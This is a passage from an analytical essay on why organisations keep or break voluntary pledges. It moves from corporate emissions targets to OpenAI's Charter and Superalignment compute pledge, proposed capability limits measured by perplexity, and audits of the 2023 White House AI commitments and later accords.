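| Silently dropped | 320 | 30.7% | It stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it |

Jiang and colleagues used published emissions to work out whether companies would have met some of the dropped targets. Among companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, 63.2% would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies, about 290 of the 1,041 fell short in total, or 28% instead of 8.5%. Only 15% of the 320 stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain why most of them stopped.

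Finnair, Finland's national airline, promised to improve its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier draft of the same research, reports that Finnair had made only 54% of that improvement in 2019 and acknowledged that it would probably miss the target. It did not report the result in 2020. By then it had announced new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some companies had better reasons for changing targets. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had replaced its 2020 target with ones for 2030 and 2050 to match government targets and the Paris climate agreement.

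Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of the failure for only three, all of which had already admitted it in their sustainability reports. Of the 78 reports they could find from companies that missed, 26 acknowledged the result, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting a target, but none issued one about missing or dropping a target.

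Jiang and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices, trading volume or environmental proposals from shareholders after a company missed its target, and no significant fall in media sentiment or environmental ratings. Media sentiment and ratings did improve when companies first announced their targets, although the 2023 draft puts the gains at only 1.3% for media sentiment and 2.1% and 3.9% for two environmental scores.

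Publicity might have mattered in two of the failures that the press reported. Around the time of the reports, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by about 5.8% relative to what the market would predict, and FedEx shares by about 4.2%. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. But share prices move for many reasons, and two cases cannot show that the missed targets caused these falls.

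Three in five companies reported that they had met their targets, even though a small reward for announcing a target and almost no penalty for missing it should encourage empty promises. Many of these companies may have meant their promises, and firms with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others that report to CDP. Others may have set easy targets, and the pandemic may have helped some by cutting production in the final year. The outcomes are also self-reported, although companies that said they had met their targets did cut emissions faster than those that admitted missing them.

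### Whether longer targets fail more often

Jiang and colleagues did not compare longer targets with shorter ones. The most direct evidence comes from *What drives companies' progress on their emission reduction targets?* (Bolay, Bjørn and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 1,528 targets at 1,030 companies using reports from 2020. Companies were making better progress on targets with longer timeframes, the opposite of what one would expect if distance undermined follow-through. Timeframe was important in all six statistical models that Bolay and colleagues tried, although in two of them it was unclear whether longer timeframes went with better or worse progress.

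Their main model also controlled for difficulty, measured as the percentage cut that the target required each year, so smaller yearly cuts do not fully explain why longer targets did better. More demanding targets had worse progress, except those approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether companies' plans match climate goals. However, the researchers had no data on company size or finances, and the yearly percentage does not capture how expensive a cut is in a given industry.

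The measure of progress also favours long targets. Bolay and colleagues scored each target by taking the share of the promised cut already achieved, subtracting the share of the time that had passed, and adding 1, so a company exactly on schedule scores 1. If two companies have cut nothing after five years, the one with a six-year target scores 0 − 0.83 + 1 = 0.17, and the one with a 30-year target scores 0 − 0.17 + 1 = 0.83. The second therefore looks much closer to being on schedule.

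Only about 13% of the targets had reached their final year, so for most of them the study measured progress rather than the outcome. Companies may also make the cheap cuts first and leave the hard ones until later, which would make a long target look most on track in its early years. The timeframe ran from the base year, against which the company measures its cuts, rather than from the announcement. Some companies that announced targets in 2015 or later used base years going back to 1990. On average, companies had already made 32% of the promised cut by the year they set the target, and 19% of the targets were already complete and so required no further cuts.

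Other studies disagree about how a target's length and difficulty affect progress. Bolay and colleagues cite Dragomir's finding that large European companies made better progress on shorter targets. In *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019) found that setting a target had no overall effect on emissions, but that companies with longer, more ambitious targets reduced their emissions. They took a long horizon as a sign of serious intent. In *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, Ioannou, Li and Serafeim found that companies with harder targets completed a larger share of them, whereas Bolay and colleagues found the reverse. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim did not convert targets to yearly cuts, which may account for some of the difference.

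Companies can also change the deadline after making a pledge. *Set & Done?* (Callery and Kim, 2025) describes companies that raise the headline percentage while reducing the effort required. For example, if a company replaces a 20% cut over ten years with a 30% cut over 20 years, the target sounds tougher, but the average cut required falls from 2 percentage points a year to 1.5. The Journal of Management Studies' summary of the research, *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, reports that companies making this kind of change later increased their near-term emissions by significantly more.

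Callery and Kim (2023), in *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management*, found that companies changed roughly half of their active targets before the target year. These changes make it hard to compare short and long targets fairly. A company about to miss a short target can replace it with a long one, which removes a failure from the short group and adds a new target to the long group. The remaining short targets will then look better than the original set, while the long group will include promises from companies that have already fallen behind.

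The overall success rate also depends on which targets are counted. Callery (2021), in *The Problem(s) with Corporate Climate Commitments*, reported that companies had attained fewer than 40% of their expired targets, well below the 61% in Jiang and colleagues' study of 2020 targets. That study counted companies instead of individual targets and left out targets that covered only a small part of a company's emissions, which may explain some of the gap.

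Net zero targets, most of which fall due in 2050, are too recent for anyone to know whether companies will meet them. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, counted 70 such commitments among 1,972 large companies in 2019 and 1,236 by 2024. They compared companies' records before and after adoption with those of similar companies that had no target at the time. They found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most of their estimates suggested small reductions but were too imprecise to confirm them. Some companies improved their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the target. A company seeking only praise would have had little reason to do this, but the improvements may have come from existing plans.

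A slow start has several possible explanations. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that a company may sensibly wait for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before spending. Waiting harms the climate even if the company reaches net zero on time, because warming depends on total emissions along the way.

### Automatic payments and fresh decisions

Delay alone does not make a promise fail. Employees in Save More Tomorrow agreed months or years in advance to increase their savings, and four-fifths of those who joined were still taking part after four pay rises. Delay might do more harm when someone has to decide again on the due date. The emissions targets and revocable pledges fit that idea, but comparing them with a savings plan cannot prove it, because the cases differ in many other ways. Pay rises hid the savers' sacrifice, and the savers kept the money. A company that cuts emissions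 may have to replace working equipment for the benefit of people who will never be its customers.

A fair test would vary both the length of the delay and whether people have to confirm their pledges, which none of these studies does. A charity could ask some donors to promise a gift for next week and others to promise one for next year. In each group, it would collect half the gifts automatically and ask the other donors to confirm before paying. If delay matters only because it lets people reconsider, the longer delay should make donors less likely to keep their promises when they have to confirm, but not when they pay automatically.

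Most companies with 2020 targets reported meeting them, so a fresh decision does not usually end in failure. Cost and outside attention also seem to matter. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in high-emitting industries, where cuts tend to be harder, met fewer of their targets and dropped more, while companies whose emissions received more press coverage met more and dropped fewer. Bolay and colleagues found better progress at companies where the board chair's pay depended on climate-related results. These are correlations, and a company with serious plans might both attract coverage and tie pay to its results.

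The cost of keeping a pledge can also change before it is due. In February 2023 the oil company BP lowered its promised cut in oil and gas production by 2030 from 40% to 25%. Aldy, Bolton and colleagues (2023) note in *Behind Schedule* that BP's share price rose after the announcement, although they attribute this largely to the soaring profits it reported at the same time. Those profits also meant that BP would give up more money for each barrel it left in the ground. BP reconsidered its pledge without waiting for the deadline, which was still seven years away.

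Disclosure rules alone may not stop companies from quietly dropping their targets. Companies in countries that require environmental disclosure were more likely to drop their 2020 targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies may have faced more pressure to succeed, which made letting a target disappear less damaging than reporting a failure. Requiring companies to report the final result of every target they announce would prevent them from dropping targets without saying so.

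An AI company can make some promises automatic more easily than others. If it promises money for safety research, it can transfer the full sum to an independent fund on the day it signs. A promise to pause training is harder to make automatic, because training continues unless somebody stops it. The company could reverse that default by keeping each new model locked until an outside evaluator approves its release. But the approval standard, like the 3% starting rate in a pension plan, could stay where someone set it years earlier, before anyone knew what the models could do. Updating it would require a new decision, which would give the company a chance to weaken it.

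## OpenAI's promises about superintelligence, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made several promises about AI far more advanced than anything it could build at the time. It published the first in its Charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with little to sell. OpenAI promised to stop competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) if a responsible competitor was close to building it first. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

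### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried that AGI development might end in a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

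Nobody could say whether a competitor had met the trigger, even though it sounds precise. The Charter doesn't specify who makes the forecast, so OpenAI could put a rival's chances at 40% while the rival put them at 60%. Success is also hard to recognise. A model might do most of a programmer's work and none of a nurse's, and economists could argue for years about whether that was "most economically valuable work". Even if OpenAI and a rival agreed that each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, which passes the suggested threshold, OpenAI could reply that the rival wasn't ahead. OpenAI would also have to judge that the competitor was safety-conscious, and it has a commercial reason not to. And because the Charter says only that a typical trigger "might be" the two-year test, OpenAI could always choose a different one.

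The clause was useful to OpenAI in the meantime. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI post, cites it and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

By then OpenAI had reportedly made the clause harder to carry out. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that describes the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave chief executive Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei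 read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman does not remember this.

A veto over mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from halting its own work or lending researchers to a rival, so Amodei's 80% may be too high. But the veto let an investor block a merger, the most complete form of assistance. OpenAI made this concession about a year after publishing the Charter, when AGI, and with it any need to stop, still seemed far off. Keeping the clause intact could have immediately complicated a deal that OpenAI needed.

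In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz suggest this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing and start cooperating. But Altman was writing about AI progress in general, while the clause applies only if a particular responsible project is about to reach AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could therefore keep competing without clearly breaking its promise.

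The clause's status is now unclear. OpenAI's April statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leaves it out. Altman writes instead that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the clause unchanged. Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the new principles don't explain the clause's absence. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

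### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike, and they had four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars.

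The compute pledge concerned AI that did not exist, but OpenAI had to start keeping it almost at once, because the researchers needed chips for their experiments. That makes it a useful comparison with the Charter. If promises fail because they come due far in the future, OpenAI should have found the compute pledge easier to keep.

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team depended on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published some work, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control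 a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Farrow and Marantz later reported that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on or closely with it. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

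Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", which fits the cheap-talk account, since the promise helped OpenAI keep its staff. Murati's reported remark also fits a more innocent explanation. The people who chose 20% may have thought about how important the problem was without asking which other teams would lose their chips, much as the students in the planning experiment packed extra hours into a distant week. But those teams would lose chips within months, so distance would explain little of the mistake.

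The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever gave no such reason and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

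Office politics may explain part of the shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems grew worse after this, and some said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win its share of the budget. Another disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

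### What 20% meant

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team would then have received the following amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Total |
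|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is a share of OpenAI's total compute, which may have grown after July 2023. If that total had doubled to 200 units, the team would have received 2 to 4 units in the first year. That is far short of 20 and somewhat short of 5, but more than the last reading requires. Under that reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing and still claim to be on schedule.

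A late start would also have let OpenAI meet the pledge with a much smaller share of its compute. If its compute tripled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth, even a final allocation of 17 units would take up only 0.6% of that year's compute. The researchers would have received most of their chips near the end of their four years.

The quarterly budget also made delay easy. Twenty units spread evenly over 16 quarters is 1.25 units a quarter. If managers skip the first quarter, they need only 1.33 in each of the others. At every budget meeting, giving the chips to a product team brings an immediate benefit and adds little to what the company must provide in each later quarter. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the same pattern in people who put off an unpleasant task with no firm date. A schedule of quarterly minimums would have prevented the delay.

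OpenAI later gave the pledge a broader meaning. In the summer of 2024 it told a group of US senators that it had committed the 20% to AI safety over several years, and that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said it was still upholding the commitment.

The original announcement gives this broad reading some support, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement introduced the new team and the 20% together, and it dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence. Safety work in general could include preventing today's chatbots from giving harmful advice, which OpenAI would have needed to do anyway. On the broad reading, the company might fulfil the pledge by counting work it already does. At least one outside commentator, Shapira, understood the original promise more narrowly, describing the 20% as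 compute for the team itself in an opinion piece that same July, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about what kind of safety research was worthwhile. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's criticism that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and they put more weight on evidence from testing real models. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces their statement. A company could reasonably cancel a research programme for that reason, but OpenAI told the senators that it was keeping the pledge.

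The four years end in July 2027, so the literal promise is not yet due. To check it, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this kind of information. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor its figures. If OpenAI had done the same in 2023, the senators would not have had to rely on its word.

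### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They presented the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

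Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also set no date for an agreement. The education researcher Downes (2026) concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

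That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already suggested what to measure. Eight days earlier its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a word or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. More generally, perplexity is

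exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss. A lower score means better prediction.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's most specific passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. He proposes that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He does not say that the limit should be 0.7.

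A limit in that range might not be far away. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the scores Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, scored about 0.876. Going from there to 0.7 would take eight years at the old pace and less than 14 months at the new one, and OpenAI's later models are already part of the way there. A promise tied to this threshold would have looked remote at the start of 2026 and pressing by the end of the year.

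Companies can't directly compare their perplexity scores, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. A common limit would have to correct for this, for example by scoring models per character of text.

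### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan wants these measures to help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but considers loss alone a poor basis for a limit.

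Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, companies train the model on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and much of its useful ability can come from this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives examples that compare loss with an index of overall capability, on which higher is better:

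| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but a lower index than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained much more heavily with reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI's published scores show the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the scores changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training.

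Kaplan also warns that a company could change its score by reorganising its training or reformatting the test. And a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

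Kaplan's objections improve the proposal technically but could also delay it. An agreement based on several measures would be harder to cheat on, but the companies would have to negotiate a threshold for each one, and in the meantime they could endorse limits in principle without having to obey any.

### Distance or loose wording

The Charter was both distant and vague, so the effects of the two can't be separated by looking at its history. Some of the vagueness came from the distance, since nobody in 2018 could have listed the tests that an AGI would pass. But even without knowing anything about future AI, OpenAI could have named a panel of outside forecasters and promised to accept their verdict on whether a rival was close to building AGI.

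The compute pledge is stronger evidence for the other explanation, that these promises were easy to make because their terms were loose. OpenAI knew in July 2023 how many chips it had and could have published a schedule for the first year. It didn't, and the remoteness of superintelligence was not the reason. The chips were also scarce and had profitable uses, which is enough to explain why managers refused the team's requests. Distance played a smaller part, because the four-year window let managers delay giving up the chips.

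Still, a partly specific promise was better than none. Because OpenAI had named a figure, the researchers could complain that they were not getting it, journalists could compare 20% with 1% or 2%, and senators could ask the company to explain. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the stop-and-assist clause. The record may therefore make specific promises look worse than vague ones, because it is easier to see when they are broken.

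The November 2026 proposal may be a better test of how distance affects commitments, but so far it sets no limit. It is more than talk, though. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and the company says it had already paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Although companies are difficult to compare, OpenAI could still set a limit for itself. Using its own scale and scores, it could promise today not to pass 0.7 until it had better monitors and an outside evaluator had approved them.

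Altman and Brockman argue that companies must follow the same rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. This argument about competition would apply equally to a limit that OpenAI's next model was about to reach. If a limit's distance in time also matters, OpenAI should be more willing to accept a binding limit it expects to reach in five years than one it expects to reach in five months, even if rivals accept the same terms in both cases.

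## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to President Joe Biden. In September 2026 six companies, including four of the original seven, made four promises to President Donald Trump. Neither document contained deadlines or penalties. Researchers have since audited the 2023 promises, and in December 2026 the companies agreed on dates for parts of the 2026 promises. The 2023 set is especially useful for comparing the effect of how demanding a promise is with the effect of how far off it is, because companies signed easy and demanding promises on the same day.

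### Eight promises signed together

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Each company promised to:

1. have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
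2. share information about dangers with other companies and governments;
3. protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways of showing that audio or images came from AI, such as watermarks;
6. publish its models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. put a priority on research into risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
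8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, and support public education about AI.

The companies' main obligations under these promises were due soon. The White House announced that the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately". The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so strictly speaking a company had no obligations until its next leading model, but the leading developers were all trying to build one. In September the White House changed the promises to cover models more powerful than the company's own best, so that a company could not avoid them by staying behind its rivals.

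The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as steps to take while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

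### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. They counted only evidence published by the companies themselves, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

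OpenAI scored highest, with public evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple came last with four indicators (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53.3%, or 16 of 30 indicators.

The results varied far more between indicators than between companies:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
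|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk named in the promise | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
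| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Supports initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight promises, companies did best on identifying AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92.2%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which was still higher than the average for any other promise. The average for rewarding people who report flaws was much lower, at 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

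The promise to secure model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators. The paper also gives an average of 22.9% for this promise, which cannot be right, because even if all five companies that scored above zero had met two indicators, the average would have been 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

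Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so the two extra months probably don't explain much of the gap. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the promises were closer to what the July group was doing anyway.

Six of the first seven companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary promises. Membership also helped companies earn a point for sharing information on risks, but that accounts for only one of the about ten indicators separating the two groups.

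The audit was generous in some ways, because the researchers credited a company for a constructive step even when it was also doing something that worked against that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cutoff. If a single example is enough to satisfy an indicator, the indicator can't show whether a company's effort is growing or shrinking.

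However, the researchers applied stricter standards than the companies did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce counted its rewards for people who report security flaws, but had not said that these covered its AI systems. Wang, Huang and colleagues had more praise for Anthropic, which keeps a web page listing each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. The page makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, though Anthropic still decides what to list.

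The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had reached similar conclusions for MIT Technology Review in July 2024. She asked the first seven companies to sign what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and rewarding outside reports.

### Security that nobody can see

A zero in the audit means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company might have kept it without publishing anything, since only the sixth promise required companies to publish information. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company with excellent security might score zero because describing its defences in detail would help a thief.

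Wang, Huang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security. But they point out that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk. For example, Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider threats in its security standard. OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment with controls on who could enter it.

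This is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show that the silent companies had poor security. Some of the 11 also had little to protect under the promise, which covered only the weights of proprietary and unreleased models. Several mostly did not develop their own models, and Meta had released the weights of its leading ones. The 17% average therefore combines broken promises, undisclosed security measures and promises that barely applied, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions.

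An inspector with private access could examine a company's security defences and publish a simple pass or fail while keeping the details confidential. The 2023 promises included no such arrangement for security. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, suit each company's business, and allow the public to verify the result. One way to do this, they suggest, is for every signatory to publish a report six months after signing.

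### Whether cost explains the ranking

The first seven companies signed all eight promises on the same day, with the same scope and no deadlines. How distant the promises were therefore can't explain why the companies reported their models' capabilities but not their defences against insiders.

The burden each pledge placed on companies better explains which pledges they kept. All 16 companies published a report on what a new model can do, which also serves as an advertisement for the model. Letting a government examine a model before release takes staff time and may reveal an awkward problem just before a launch. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Protecting weights properly means restricting what a company's own researchers can access, which slows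 their work, and few customers would notice the added security.

Some results don't fit, though. Supporting public education about AI would cost a large company almost nothing, yet no company earned that point. Rewards for reporting flaws are also cheap, and a company has good reason to advertise them, since it wants reports, so secrecy is unlikely to explain the low score there. Wang, Huang and colleagues connect the low score to earlier research, which found that companies' policies on such reports were unclear and that outside researchers feared legal action for testing AI systems. Companies may be more worried about inviting strangers to look for faults than about paying the rewards.

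No one has measured what each promise cost to keep, so the ranking by cost is partly guesswork. The ranking also leaves out what a company gains from keeping a promise. The best explanation for the pattern seems to be that companies mostly kept the promises their customers, recruits or industry partners would reward, and neglected those that only the public would value.

Many companies may also have needed to change little. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, observed in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that the first signatories might already have been following most of the promises. Suppose a company satisfied 14 indicators in June 2023 and 16 at the end of 2024. It would score 53% in the audit, but the promises could account for at most two of the 16 indicators. To estimate the promises' effect, researchers would need to score the same companies just before they signed, and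 ideally compare them with similar companies that never signed.

The audit therefore provides little evidence that the promises worked. There is good evidence in it, though, that a short horizon isn't enough to make companies keep their promises. These promises were near-term, yet after 15 months or more the average company could show that it had kept only about half of them.

### The Munich election accord

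In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, signed an accord with an even clearer time limit. It covered deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as fake recordings of candidates. Other companies joined later. The US presidential election was less than nine months away, and many other countries voted sooner.

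The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, develop tools for tracing AI content, and tell the public what they were doing. They also promised to seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms and deal with it appropriately, but they did not promise to remove it. A company that looked for fake recordings, found one and left it online with a small label could say it had kept its promise.

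The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reviewed the signatories' record a year later. Many companies had announced measures in line with the accord, but the Brennan Center found their progress hard to verify because the accord had no shared measures of success and did not require companies to report their actions. Although the election date made it clear when the companies should have acted, it did not help anyone decide whether they had done enough.

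The Munich accord was loosely worded, the same weakness that Wang, Huang and colleagues found in the White House promises, even though it concerned a single year and a single problem. Companies are more likely to keep promises about elections, because journalists and politicians watch closely and a platform that spreads a damaging fake can expect criticism within hours. The loose wording may therefore have mattered less than it would for a problem that gets less attention, such as the security of model weights.

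### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All of their companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 promises. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the accord.

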